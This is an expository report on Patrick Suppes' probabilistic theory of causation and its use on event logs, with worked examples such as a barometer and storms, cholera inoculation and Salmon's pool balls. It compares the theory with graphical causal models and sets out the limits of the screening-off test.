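# Suppes' prima facie theory of probabilistic causation and its use as a cheaper alternative to graphical causal models

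## Events, conditional probability and causal graphs

Probabilistic causation is a family of philosophical theories in which a cause makes its effect more likely, though the effect doesn't always follow and can occur without that cause. Most smokers never develop lung cancer, but under these theories smoking causes it because smokers develop it more often than non-smokers. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave one of the main versions in *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). For Suppes, an event is a prima facie cause of a later event if it raises that event's probability. It is also a genuine cause if no earlier event explains the connection away.

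Computer scientists have since applied Suppes' theory to event data, which are records of which events occurred and when, collected by observation rather than experiment. The better-known tool for such data is the graphical causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Learning a full diagram from a large record can take a great deal of computation, whereas a program can check Suppes' conditions by counting. The question throughout this report is how far counting can replace the diagram, and a little probability theory is enough to show why the answer is not obvious.

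### A log of events

Suppose a weather station keeps a log for 100 days. A sensor on the roof registers any sharp drop in air pressure overnight. At breakfast a clerk notes whether the column in an old mercury barometer has fallen, and later in the day the clerk enters the time of any storm. The first three days look like this:

| Day | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 | Air pressure drops |
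| 1 | 07:30 | Mercury column falls |
| 1 | 16:45 | Storm begins |
| 2 | 07:30 | Mercury column falls |
| 3 | 03:25 | Air pressure drops |
| 3 | 14:05 | Storm begins |

Which of these events influence which? The barometer is a standard example in this literature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits it to a 1969 work by Jeffrey. The figures below are invented, as is the detail that the barometer sticks on some days and slips on others.

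| Overnight pressure | Mercury | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | Falls | 30 | 24 |
| Drops | Does not fall | 10 | 8 |
| Steady | Falls | 10 | 1 |
| Steady | Does not fall | 50 | 5 |

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and is defined only when P(B) is above zero. The mercury fell on 40 days and a storm followed on 25 of them, so P(storm | mercury falls) is 25/40, or 0.625. Storms came on 38 of the 100 days, so P(storm) is 0.38. Storms came on 13 of the 60 days when the mercury did not fall, so P(storm | mercury does not fall) is about 0.217.

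Two events A and B are independent if P(A|B) = P(A), and correlated otherwise. For example, two tosses of a fair coin are independent because heads on the first leaves the chance of heads on the second at one half. The mercury and the storms are correlated.

Probabilities calculated from the counts in a finite log only approximate the true values. Philosophers have also long disagreed about what the true values are. Most writers on probabilistic causation take them to be long-run frequencies or physical propensities, while Suppes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats probability as a feature of a model of a scientific theory. The arithmetic is the same on all these views.

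### Probability raising and its symmetry

There are two natural ways to write "B raises the probability of A". One compares P(A|B) with P(A), the other compares P(A|B) with P(A|not-B). Reichenbach and Suppes used the first, and some later writers prefer the second. The choice makes no difference to the verdict, because P(A) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not-B) × P(A|not-B)

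Subtracting both sides from P(A|B) gives

P(A|B) − P(A) = P(not-B) × [P(A|B) − P(A|not-B)]

As long as P(not-B) is above zero, P(A|B) exceeds P(A) exactly when it exceeds P(A|not-B). The two differences can still differ in size, which matters if the difference is used as a score. In the log, P(A|B) − P(A) is 0.245 and P(A|B) − P(A|not-B) is about 0.408.

The other fact about probability raising is more awkward. Dividing P(A|B) by P(A) gives

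P(A|B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)] = P(B|A) / P(B)

The middle expression stays the same if A and B are swapped, so if B raises the probability of A, A raises the probability of B by the same factor. In Appendix 2 of a book on probabilistic causality, Ellery Eells (1991) lists six equivalent inequalities of this kind, three in each direction. In the log, P(mercury falls | storm) is 25/38, or about 0.66, while P(mercury falls) is 0.40. An afternoon storm therefore raises the probability that the mercury fell that morning, although nobody thinks the storm caused the morning's reading.

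Probability raising alone cannot separate cause from effect, so a theory built on it needs a further condition. The simplest is temporal priority, which requires a cause to occur before its effect and is easy to apply because event data come with time stamps. Temporal priority rules out a storm as the cause of an earlier fall in a barometer's mercury. It does not rule out the fall as a cause of the storm, because the fall comes first and raises the storm's probability, even though it does not cause the storm.

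### Partitions and screening off

We need a third event to deal with the barometer. *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (Suppes, 1984) defines a partition as a collection of incompatible and exhaustive events, so exactly one of them must occur. The six faces of a die form a partition of the possible throws, and "pressure drops" and "pressure stays steady" form a partition of the nights in the log.

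An event C screens B off from A if P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), so given C, B makes no difference to the probability of A. After a drop in pressure, a storm came on 80% of the days when the mercury fell (24 of 30) and 80% of the days when it did not (8 of 10). After a steady night, a storm came on 10% of days whether or not the mercury fell. Each member of the partition therefore screens the fall in the mercury off from the storm.

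The drop in pressure is a common cause of the falling mercury and the storms, and it produces the whole overall correlation between them. Three quarters of the days with falling mercury followed a drop in pressure, compared with one sixth of the other days, so the first group has far more storms whether or not the barometer affects them.

Screening off can also arise when an event lies between a cause and its effect. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who already have HIV, how they caught it makes no difference to their chance of developing AIDS. Infection screens off unprotected sex from AIDS, even though unprotected sex is an indirect cause of AIDS. The equation is the same as in the barometer case, but the screening event now occurs after the supposed cause instead of before it. This is why Suppes tests for spurious causes using only events that occur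 before the supposed cause.

### From constant conjunction to probability

Modern theories of causation start with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarizes his view, we say that A causes B when the two always occur together, and the necessity we seem to find in the connection is just our certainty that B will follow, so causation is constant conjunction.

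The most obvious problem is that few causes always produce their effects. Smokers differ in their genes and in their exposure to other carcinogens such as asbestos, and if quantum mechanics is right, some events have no sufficient conditions at all. A defender of Hume could reply that enough detail would always reveal a regularity without exceptions. In *Probabilistic Causality*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon called that reply a declaration of faith. A perfect regularity can also exist without causation. Salt under a sorcerer's hex always dissolves in water, but the hex has nothing to do with it.

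Probability raising tolerates exceptions, and it rules out the hex as a cause because unhexed salt dissolves just as reliably. So, according to *Probability and Causality* (1982), most philosophers who have written on probabilistic causality want to replace constant conjunction with positive statistical relevance, another name for probability raising. As we saw in the log, this change is not enough to solve two further problems with Hume's account, telling cause from effect and weeding out spurious regularities like the barometer's.

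Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, worked out the first full theory in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to Hofer-Szabó in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, Reichenbach wanted to define causation in terms of probabilities, and then the order of time in terms of causation. He therefore could not use time order to define causation, and relied instead on a pattern called the conjunctive fork. For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, a blown fuse would make each failure more probable, and the two failures are independent given the state of the fuse. Reichenbach thought that in our world, many correlated pairs of events have an earlier event that plays the fuse's role and no later one that does, while the reverse is rare or unknown. He took the direction in which such forks open to be the direction from cause to effect.

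The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes temporal priority in Reichenbach's definition of a cause, which makes it equivalent to the definition Suppes reached independently. Salmon, however, stresses that Reichenbach left the condition out and tried to derive it. The dispute makes no practical difference to a reader with a time-stamped log, but it shows that causal direction could conceivably come from something other than time order.

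The statistician I. J. Good published "A Causal Calculus" in two parts in 1961 and 1962, with 24 axioms and 18 theorems. Good simply stipulated that causes come first, as Suppes would later. What sets Good apart from both of the others is the attempt to measure how strong a cause is. The tendency of F to cause E is

Q(E:F) = log [P(not-E | not-F) / P(not-E | F)]

The ratio is the probability that E does not occur when F is absent, divided by the probability that E does not occur when F is present. In the log, no storm follows 90% of steady nights and 20% of nights when the pressure drops, so the ratio is 4.5. Good conditioned both probabilities on the state of the world just before F, which changes the result for the mercury. Its ratio is about 2.1 on the raw counts, but 1 when the pressure is held fixed, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Salmon at first objected that Q measures only correlation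 and would imply that barometers tend to cause storms, but he marked the criticism as incorrect when he reprinted the essay.

Another of Salmon's objections has held up better. Good wanted the strength of a causal chain to depend only on the strengths of its links, but Salmon's *Causality and Explanation* describes two games in which it does not. In each game, the player throws a four-sided die, which leads with probability 3/4 to a favourable deck of 16 cards and otherwise to a poorer one. The player then draws a card from that deck and wins if it is red.

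| | Red cards in favourable deck | Red cards in poorer deck | Q for the link from deck to red card | Chance of red after the throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 | log 3 | 10/16 |
| Second game | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 | log 3 | 13/16 |

Each link, from the throw to the favourable deck and from that deck to a red card, has the same strength in both games. Yet the throw raises the player's chance of a red card more in the second game, since without a throw that chance is zero in both. Reducing a pair of probabilities to one number loses information needed to assess the whole chain. This objection does not rule out Q as a measure for a single link.

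Suppes avoided the difficulty by offering no measure of strength. The 1970 theory sorts causes into kinds and does not rank them.

### General and actual causation

The counts in the log concern kinds of event. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer also concerns kinds of event, and philosophers call it a claim about general causation. The claim that Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer is about actual causation, and it can be true only if Jill smoked heavily and developed lung cancer.

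Knowing all the relevant probabilities may not be enough to determine what caused a particular event. Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits and breaks it, and Billy's misses. Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, even though it raised the probability that it would and throws like his do break bottles.

Suppes' position is not entirely clear. Hitchcock (1993) notes that Eells built separate theories for general and individual causation, while Suppes seems to have meant one theory to be neutral between them. In the 1984 paper, Suppes described general relations as averages and said that a full account of an individual relation depends on the detailed path of that individual's history. For example, the average life expectancy of 45-year-old American men is easy to state, but an estimate for one of them may change a good deal once his ancestry and health are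 known. Germund Hesslow had argued that any step from statistical generalisations to individual causes is invalid. Suppes agreed that the step is not logically valid, but replied that it is an ordinary inference under uncertainty, which people make whenever they know little about a case beyond the averages.

This seems right as a defence of educated guesses, but it does not help with Billy's case, where the probabilities are known and the missing information is where the rocks went. Good had tried to quantify both general and actual causation. De Craecker explains in *Actual Causation* that Good's calculus first measures the general tendency of one event to cause another, then uses that measure to construct the degree to which one actually caused the other. Someone who counts events in a log is working at the general level, and can say that pressure drops cause storms but not what caused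 the storm on day 3.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a diagram of variables in which arrows connect some of the pairs and no path along the arrows returns to its start. In a causal graph, each arrow marks a direct cause. The graph for the weather station has arrows from pressure to mercury and from pressure to storm, but none between mercury and storm. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If smoking causes lung cancer only through tar in the lungs, adding tar to the diagram replaces the arrow from smoking to lung cancer with a chain of two arrows. Inferring arrows from probabilities requires further assumptions, chiefly the Markov and faithfulness conditions. Probability raising concerns two events at a time, while a causal graph describes all the variables together, including which pairs have no arrow between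 them.

Graphs also make it easier to distinguish seeing that something has happened from making it happen. When the clerk sees that the mercury has fallen, the chance of a storm that day is 0.625, because the reading is evidence about the pressure. If the clerk instead forces the column down by hand every morning, that is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(mercury falls). It removes the arrow from pressure to mercury, since the clerk's hand now fixes the reading regardless of the pressure. Storms still occur on 38% of days. So P(storm | mercury falls) is 0.625 and P(storm | do(mercury falls)) is 0.38, and counting storms on the days when the mercury fell by itself gives only the first probability.

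## Suppes' definitions of prima facie, spurious and genuine causes

Suppes' 1970 theory starts with a loose test that many pairs of events pass, then discards those that pass only because of an earlier event.

### Prima facie causes

Suppes treats events as instantaneous and gives each one a time. Let Bₛ be the event B at time s, and Aₜ the event A at time t. In the 1970 definition, as set out by Reiss, in *Suppes’ Probabilistic Theory of Causality and Causal Inference in Economics*, Bₛ is a prima facie cause of Aₜ if and only if

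- s is earlier than t,
- P(Bₛ) > 0, and
- P(Aₜ|Bₛ) > P(Aₜ).

For Suppes, an event B is a prima facie cause of an event A if B occurs before A and raises the probability of A. B must also have nonzero probability, so that the probability of A given B is defined. If B occurs first and lowers the probability of A, B is a negative cause of A. It is then a prima facie cause of not-A, since the probabilities of A and not-A add up to one.

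Suppes applies the definition to some cholera records that Greenwood and Yule published in 1915.

| | Escaped cholera | Caught cholera | Total | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | 276 | 3 | 279 | 0.989 |
| Not inoculated | 473 | 66 | 539 | 0.878 |
| Everyone | 749 | 69 | 818 | 0.916 |

The probability of escaping cholera is 0.989 given inoculation and 0.916 overall, so inoculation is a prima facie cause of escaping it. (The 1984 paper mistakenly gives the second figure as 0.912, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) The difference looks small because most people escaped cholera even without inoculation. However, 12.2% of the uninoculated caught it, about eleven times the rate of 1.1% among the inoculated.

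Suppes' other medical example is much less clear-cut. In 1967, Norwegian men aged 45 to 75 answered a questionnaire about their diet, from which Bjelke estimated their vitamin A intake. Of the 8,278 men alive at the start of 1968, 2,642 had a low intake. By March 1973, the national cancer registry listed 19 lung carcinomas of the relevant type among the 8,278 men, 14 of them in the low-intake group. The probability of a carcinoma was therefore 14/2,642, or 0.0053, given a low intake, and 19/8,278, or 0.0023, overall. The first probability is higher, so low intake of vitamin A is a prima facie cause of lung cancer.

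"Prima facie" means "at first sight". A pair of events with this label has passed one test, and further data may still overturn the result. Suppes thought that 19 cases justified another study, but not telling heavy smokers to eat carrots. He added that perhaps most scientific work on causes is tentative in the same way, and decisive results come mainly from science far from the frontier.

The definition extends to quantities, such as the amount of vitamin A a person eats. In *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, Suppes (1982) calls an earlier quantity Y a weak prima facie cause of a later quantity X if, for every pair of thresholds x and y, learning that Y is at least y does not lower the probability that X is at least x. Suppes shows that the ordinary correlation between X and Y, if it is defined, then cannot be negative. Statisticians already searched for spurious correlations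 by holding a third variable constant, and Suppes' next definition does much the same for events.

### Spurious and genuine causes

The 1970 book contains two definitions of a spurious cause. "Sense two", the more demanding, uses a partition. Bₛ is a spurious cause of Aₜ in sense two if it is a prima facie cause of Aₜ and there is a partition at some time r, earlier than s, such that for every member Cᵣ of the partition

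- P(Bₛ and Cᵣ) > 0, and
- P(Aₜ|Bₛ and Cᵣ) = P(Aₜ|Cᵣ).

The barometer fits this exactly, since both a drop in pressure and a steady night screen the mercury off from the storm. "Sense one" needs only a single earlier event Cᵣ that satisfies the same two lines, together with one further inequality:

P(Aₜ|Bₛ and Cᵣ) ≥ P(Aₜ|Bₛ)

A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious, so there are also two senses of "genuine".

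Any cause that is spurious in sense two is also spurious in sense one. P(Aₜ|Bₛ) is a weighted average of P(Aₜ|Bₛ and Cᵣ) across the partition, so at least one of those values must be at least as large as the average. The member of the partition with that value is the single event that sense one requires.

The reverse does not hold. *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* (Hitchcock, 2010) gives the numbers that Suppes used to argue for a screening-off test, which I apply here to an invented journey. Half of all travellers start early. Early starters take the coast road or the valley road with equal probability. Late starters take each of those roads with probability 0.25 and a mountain road with probability 0.5. Travellers on the coast or valley road arrive on time with probability 0.5, whatever their starting time, and those on the mountain road never do.

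| Chance of arriving on time | Takes the coast road | Takes another road |
|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late starters | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| All travellers | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Taking the coast road is a prima facie cause of arriving on time. Suppes thought that once a traveller has started early, the chance of arriving on time is already 0.5 and the coast road adds nothing to it. Starting early therefore makes the coast road a spurious cause in sense one. The partition into early and late starts does not make it spurious in sense two, because the road matters a good deal to late starters. The starting time affects arrival through the choice of road, so, as Hitchcock points out, it is not a common cause of the two. Sense one therefore classes a link in a causal chain as spurious, which seems a good reason to prefer sense two.

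Reiss illustrates the difference between the two senses with people who pass a homeless person. Noticing the person makes most people feel empathy but has no effect on extreme psychopaths, so psychopathy is supposed to make noticing a spurious cause of empathy in sense one only. But the example fails the extra inequality, since psychopaths who notice the person presumably feel less empathy than people in general who notice. It works if we replace the psychopaths with saints, who feel empathy for the homeless whether or not they notice anyone.

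In *Probabilistic causality: from Hume via Suppes to Granger* (1983), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn says that Suppes hardly justified that inequality, and proposes replacing it with the requirement that the screening event actually occurred. Without this requirement, almost any cause would be spurious because of some possible past that never happened. Under Spohn's version, noticing the homeless person is spurious only for a walker who really is a psychopath. Sense two doesn't need this requirement because exactly one member of a partition always occurs. Spohn reads Suppes as undecided between the two senses in 1970, but the 1984 paper defines spurious causes only with a partition, and Salmon uses the same version.

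Both definitions require two probabilities to be exactly equal, which finite data rarely deliver. Suppes therefore also defined an ε-spurious cause, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. In *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (2012), Kleinberg and Mishra state the definition for a single earlier event, replacing the equality with

|P(Aₜ|Bₛ and Cᵣ) − P(Aₜ|Cᵣ)| < ε

Suppose storms had followed 25 of the 30 days when both the pressure and the mercury fell, instead of 24. The chance of a storm after a drop in pressure would be 0.825 overall and 0.833 when the mercury also fell. The falling mercury would no longer be a spurious cause under the strict definition, but it would be ε-spurious for an ε of 0.01.

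Kleinberg and Mishra regard the choice of ε as the main problem. In the vitamin A study, low intake raised the probability of a carcinoma by only 0.003, because lung cancer was rare in the sample. With an ε of 0.01, any irrelevant earlier fact, such as being born on an even or an odd day, would be enough to make low intake ε-spurious. An ε that suits storms is therefore too large for rare diseases. Kleinberg and Mishra also object that one such earlier event is enough to make a cause spurious, even if the cause makes a large difference alongside hundreds of other factors.

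Suppes' tests can only remove candidates from the list of prima facie causes, but Spohn argues that new information should sometimes add to it. Suppose patients with a certain neurosis recover equally quickly overall with or without psychoanalysis, but the treatment slows recovery in rich patients and speeds it up in poor ones. Psychoanalysis is then not a prima facie cause of early recovery, so Suppes' definitions permanently exclude it, even though it helps poor patients. A program that discards every pair that fails the prima facie test will miss causes of this kind.

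### Direct and indirect causes

As with HIV infection and AIDS, an event between a cause and its effect can screen off the cause even though the cause influenced the effect. In Spohn's example, once we know what happened to the money supply, a rise in a central bank's interest rate may not further change the probability of inflation.

Suppes calls a prima facie cause Bₛ of Aₜ indirect if there is a partition at some time m between s and t whose every member screens Bₛ off from Aₜ, and direct if there is no such partition. The definitions of "indirect" and "spurious in sense two" are identical except for the time of the partition.

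Direct causes need not be genuine. The weather log has no events between breakfast and the storm, so the falling mercury is a direct cause by this definition, even though it is spurious. Whether a cause is direct also depends on how finely the model divides time. Spohn notes that a model with one time step per day can contain a direct cause whose effect comes a day later, even if a continuous process connects the two.

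### Why causes need not be sufficient

Suppes opened his 1970 book with how people ordinarily talk about causes. Someone who says that thunder frightened a child does not mean that thunder always frightens that child. According to Reiss, Suppes thought we speak this way largely because we seldom know all the factors that affect an outcome but still describe the ones we know in causal terms. Suppes also believed that the fundamental laws of nature are probabilistic, but his definitions do not depend on that belief.

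Germund Hesslow objected that statistics in biology and social science often presuppose determinism. If Jones has a universally fatal disease, takes a new medicine and recovers, we credit the medicine because we can eliminate the other possible causes. This seems to work only if something must have caused the recovery. Suppes replied that almost no disease is universally fatal. Patients recover from pneumonia without treatment, and doctors have to judge a new medicine against those recoveries. Someone who believed that most recoveries, but not all, have an identifiable cause could still reasonably credit Jones's medicine. Suppes claimed that nobody reading the medical literature would find any need for the determinism Hesslow described.

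The example of smoking supports Suppes' rejection of determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a set of conditions under which smokers always develop lung cancer and non-smokers never do. Researchers who reject determinism can still look for further causes after finding one, but Suppes admitted he had no algorithm for deciding when to stop.

*Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (Suppes, 1988) also gives a practical argument for using probabilities. Recording the path of every particle in a small sample of gas would leave us with data we could not use. Similarly, an engineer studying a telephone exchange wants to know how the distribution of calls behaves and has little interest in each call. Probabilities describe this aggregate behaviour whether or not the underlying process is deterministic.

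### Causes relative to a model

The cholera table records no event earlier than inoculation, so nothing in it could make inoculation a spurious cause, and inoculation counts as genuine by default. If the table had also recorded who had clean water beforehand, inoculation might have turned out to be spurious.

In his 1982 paper, Suppes defines a genuine cause relative to a set of concepts and says that there is no absolute notion of one. He defends this restriction in his 1984 paper on the grounds that anyone free to invent earlier events after seeing the data could make every prima facie cause spurious. The probabilities also depend on a model, which Spohn makes explicit by fixing one probability space, the list of possible events with their probabilities, before giving any definitions. According to Henschen's *Causality and probability*, Suppes also allowed a version with background information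 K, in which a prima facie cause B of A must satisfy P(A|B and K) > P(A|K).

One of Suppes' favourite illustrations is a learning model developed with W. K. Estes in 1959. On each trial a subject makes one of two responses, and the experimenter then reinforces one of them. If the current probability of the first response is p, it becomes

- (1 − θ)p + θ after reinforcement of the first response, and
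- (1 − θ)p after reinforcement of the second,

where θ is the rate of learning. With θ at 0.2, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6 or falls to 0.4.

Suppose that the experimenter reinforces at random, regardless of what the subject does. A subject who makes the first response is then more likely to make it again on the next trial, because the response is a sign that past reinforcement favoured it. Each response is therefore a prima facie cause of the next. But the two formulas contain only the starting probability, the learning rate and the reinforcements, so the history of reinforcement before a response screens it off from the next one, which makes the responses spurious causes. In *Some Remarks on Probalistic Causes* (2005), Suppes stresses that this requires the whole history, not just the last one or two reinforcements.

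The 1982 paper extends the model to several people whose reinforcements may depend on one another's responses. One person's response can be a prima facie cause of another person's later response, but in the model only the reinforcements are genuine causes. An observer who had only a log of the responses would conclude that the people were influencing one another, and could not discover the mistake from the log.

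By 2005 Suppes thought that no account in terms of probability alone was satisfactory, and wanted investigators of causes to have a particular scientific model in mind in nearly every case. Reiss infers that using probability purely empirically, without a theory, falls outside Suppes' framework, and quotes a 1994 passage in which Suppes doubts that anyone can identify a complete set of common causes from data alone. This inference may be too strict, because Reiss also says that a single experiment can supply the framework, and the cholera records came with almost no theory. It seems fairer to say that Suppes' definitions apply to a bare log of events, but that "genuine" then means only that nothing else in the log explains the connection away.

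### From averages to individual cases

Hesslow's other objection was that no inference from general statistics to individual causes is valid. Suppes, who described himself as close to a Bayesian, replied that probabilities can be degrees of belief, which apply directly to single events. On this view, the probability of a single event does not have to be deduced from a general frequency.

An estimate of one man's life expectancy averages over everything the estimator does not know, weighting each possibility by its probability. Someone who sees heavy clouds and a falling barometer expects rain that afternoon from two generalisations, while a meteorologist would use many more. Neither has a fixed rule for applying the generalisations to that particular afternoon, and Suppes says that both must use judgement.

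This explains how people can hold reasonable beliefs about individual causes, but not what makes those beliefs true. To explain that, the 1970 book distinguishes potential from actual causes. The definitions above describe potential causes, and *Time, Chance, and Action* (2013) summarizes Suppes' view of actual causation as potential causation that actually occurs. Spohn includes the same requirement in the definitions by stipulating that both events take place. Billy's throw would still count as an actual cause of the broken bottle, because both events took place. In 2005 Suppes doubted that many examples of this kind matter much to science.

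### What time order gains and loses

Requiring causes to precede their effects gives causation a direction and separates spurious causes from indirect ones, but Suppes assumes this asymmetry rather than explaining it. The definitions also rule out simultaneous causes. The 1982 paper concedes some basis for believing in them and sets the question aside. When two distant, simultaneous events are correlated, Suppes advises looking for an earlier common cause. According to the 1988 paper, special relativity requires only a small change to the definitions. A cause must lie in the past light cone of its effect, meaning that light leaving the cause could have reached the effect by the time it occurred.

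Real events also have duration. In *Scientific Causal Talk*, a reply to a critic, Suppes (1981) agreed that instantaneous events are not adequate in general and expected the extension to longer events to be feasible but technically complicated. *Time, Chance, and Action* requires only that the cause begin before the effect ends. If a heater runs from six until nine and a room is warm from seven until ten, the heater's running meets this condition as a cause of the warmth. But the warmth also begins before the heater stops, so on this condition alone each could be the cause of the other. Overlapping events need a further condition to determine which is the cause.

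Coarse time stamps cause a similar problem. Henschen reports the economist Kevin Hoover's objection that macroeconomic data usually come quarterly or yearly, so a cause and its effect often fall in the same period. Measuring more often does not always help, because nothing is produced during some hours of the day, and a figure for gross national product that fell to zero every night would be meaningless.

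Suppose the weather log gave dates but no times. The pressure drop, the falling mercury and the storm would all share a date, so no pair of them would satisfy temporal priority. If a program ignored same-day pairs, it would miss the real link between pressure and storms. If it accepted them in both directions, it would again count storms as a cause of falling mercury. The program also could not use the pressure drop to identify the falling mercury as a spurious cause of storms, because the log would not show that the pressure changed first.

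Wrong times can be worse than missing ones, and they are hard to notice. A time stamp often records when someone observed an event, which may be long after it happened. The dates in the cancer registry are not when the tumours began to grow, and some tumours may have been growing before the men described their diets. In the weather log, suppose the pressure sensor uploads its readings at nine in the morning and the log records the time of the upload. The drop in pressure then appears to come after the clerk's breakfast reading and before the storm. The counts are unchanged, and the pressure still screens the mercury off from the storm. But because the drop in pressure is now recorded between the fall in the mercury and the storm, Suppes' definitions classify the falling mercury as a genuine, indirect cause of the storm.

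## Spurious causes and the limits of the screening-off test

Accurate time stamps remove one source of false "genuine" causes, but they don't help when a common cause is missing from the data or recorded incorrectly, which is a more common source. Suppes' screening-off test gives the right answer about the barometer because the station also records the air pressure correctly. Exact probabilities show how much the test depends on the pressure record more clearly than the counts from 100 days do.

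### A barometer and an imperfect gauge

Suppose the air pressure is low on 30% of nights. The mercury falls with probability 0.9 after a low-pressure night and 0.1 after any other. A storm follows with probability 0.8 after a low-pressure night and 0.05 after any other, whatever the mercury does. The overall probability of a storm is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

The mercury falls on 34% of days, made up of 27% after low pressure and 7% after other nights. So

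P(storm | mercury falls) = (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.05) / 0.34 ≈ 0.65

The fall in a barometer's mercury comes before the storm and raises the storm's probability from 0.275 to 0.65, which makes it a prima facie cause. Once we know the air pressure, the fall makes no difference to the storm's probability, so it is a spurious cause.

Now suppose the log contains only a separate gauge's midnight reading of the pressure, not the actual pressure. The gauge is right on 90% of nights, and its errors are unrelated to the barometer's.

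| Gauge at midnight | Chance of a storm | Chance of a storm if the mercury also falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reads low | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Does not read low | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The gauge does not screen the mercury off from the storm, because the mercury carries additional information about the pressure. When the gauge reads low, the pressure is low 79% of the time, and this rises to 97% when the mercury also falls. If the mercury falls but the gauge does not read low, the two equally reliable instruments give conflicting readings, and the chance of a storm is 0.275, the same as without either reading.

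Under Suppes' definitions, the falling mercury counts as a genuine cause of storms if the gauge reading is the only event logged before the mercury falls. The gauge reading also counts as a genuine cause, since nothing in the log comes before it. More observations of the same events would not change this, because both results follow from the true probabilities, not from estimates.

A better gauge would shrink the error without removing it. With a gauge that is right 99% of the time, the falling mercury still raises the chance of a storm from 0.783 to 0.798 when the gauge reads low, and from 0.053 to 0.078 when it does not. An ε of 0.03 would be large enough to discard the mercury here, but even an ε of 0.1 would be too small for the first gauge. Choosing ε well requires knowing how accurate the gauge is, which we can't learn from the log alone.

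### Common causes missing from the log

The rationale for looking for a screening event at all comes from Reichenbach's common cause principle. Suppose A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other. According to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, they then have a common cause C, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, such that

- C screens A off from B, and so does not-C, and
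- C raises the probability of A and the probability of B.

These conditions are enough to produce the correlation, and they also determine its size:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not-C)] × [P(B|C) − P(B|not-C)]

For the mercury and the storm, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.126. The mercury falls and a storm follows on 21.95% of days, compared with 9.35% if the two were independent, and the difference is again 0.126.

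Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, argues for the principle that every such correlation has a common cause. If two events are correlated, he reasons, their causes must be correlated too, and so must the causes of those causes. Unless the two histories meet somewhere, this would mean an endless series of coincidences. The argument assumes that causes determine their effects, so it gives less support to the principle for the chancy events that Suppes had in mind.

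Even if the principle is true, the common cause it implies may be missing from the data. Two linked users of a website may like the same song because they share a taste that the site did not record. Papineau concludes that we can be sure of a cause only if we have taken every confounding influence into account. Suppes' definitions have no label for a pair of events that may have an unrecorded common cause, whereas some causal graphs mark such a pair with a two-headed arrow.

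However, not every hidden event could explain away a given correlation. If C and not-C both screen B off from A, then

P(A|B) − P(A|not-B) = [P(C|B) − P(C|not-B)] × [P(A|C) − P(A|not-C)]

The first bracket cannot exceed 1, so C must make at least as much difference to A as B appears to make. In the cholera records, the share that escaped the disease was about 11 percentage points higher among the inoculated. Clean water could account for the whole gap only if it improved people's chances of escaping by at least 11 points. If it improved them by 20 points, clean water would also have to be about 56 points more common among the inoculated. No one could rule that out from the table alone, though someone who knew the local water supply might be able to.

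### Salmon's pool balls

The test can also fail when the log records the common cause perfectly. In an example from Salmon, a novice at pool tries to sink the 8-ball in one far corner pocket. The balls are positioned so that the 8-ball goes in if, and almost only if, the cue ball goes into the other far corner pocket. The player has an even chance of sinking the 8-ball. If both balls drop, the 8-ball drops first.

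Few shots send the cue ball into that pocket, so the 8-ball's drop raises the probability that the cue ball will drop and is a prima facie cause of it. The shot is the obvious common cause, but the probability that the cue ball drops is 1/2 given the shot and 1 given both the shot and the 8-ball's drop. The shot therefore does not screen off one ball's drop from the other's, and when only these three events are considered, the 8-ball's drop counts as a genuine cause of the cue ball's drop.

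Both balls leave the same collision, so the path of one is evidence about the collision even if we already know that the player took the shot. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* recounts that Salmon called this pattern an interactive fork and added it alongside Reichenbach's conjunctive fork.

Salmon admitted that an earlier event, the combined motion of both balls just after they collide, does screen off one ball's drop from the other's. But he thought this event artificial, and wanted a theory that could handle the example using only the shot and the two drops. Suppes replied that there was no reason to expect a theory to do this. Any onlooker can see the shot and the drops, but the real explanation lies in the forces and directions at impact, which take careful investigation to measure. Even Aristotle's physics could not have supplied that explanation, so Suppes asked why untutored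 common sense should be able to.

Suppes seems right about where the explanation lies, but his reply implies that the obvious events are not enough to rule out the false cause. A program with a log of shots and pocketed balls would still report that the 8-ball's drop caused the cue ball's. Salmon's solution was to require a continuous physical process from cause to effect. This gives the right answer, because no such process runs from one drop to the other, but a log of separate events does not show which processes connect them.

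### When an earlier event fixes a later one

The opposite error is to classify a real cause as spurious, as happened with the coast road under sense one. Suppose the traffic light at a pedestrian crossing turns red whenever someone presses the button, and at no other time. An approaching car stops with probability 0.95 if the light is red. Given a button press, learning that the light is red doesn't change the probability that the car stops, because the light is always red in that case. The button press is a single earlier event that screens off the red light, so the light is a spurious cause in sense one. But the light is a real cause of the car stopping, because drivers respond to it and many never see the button.

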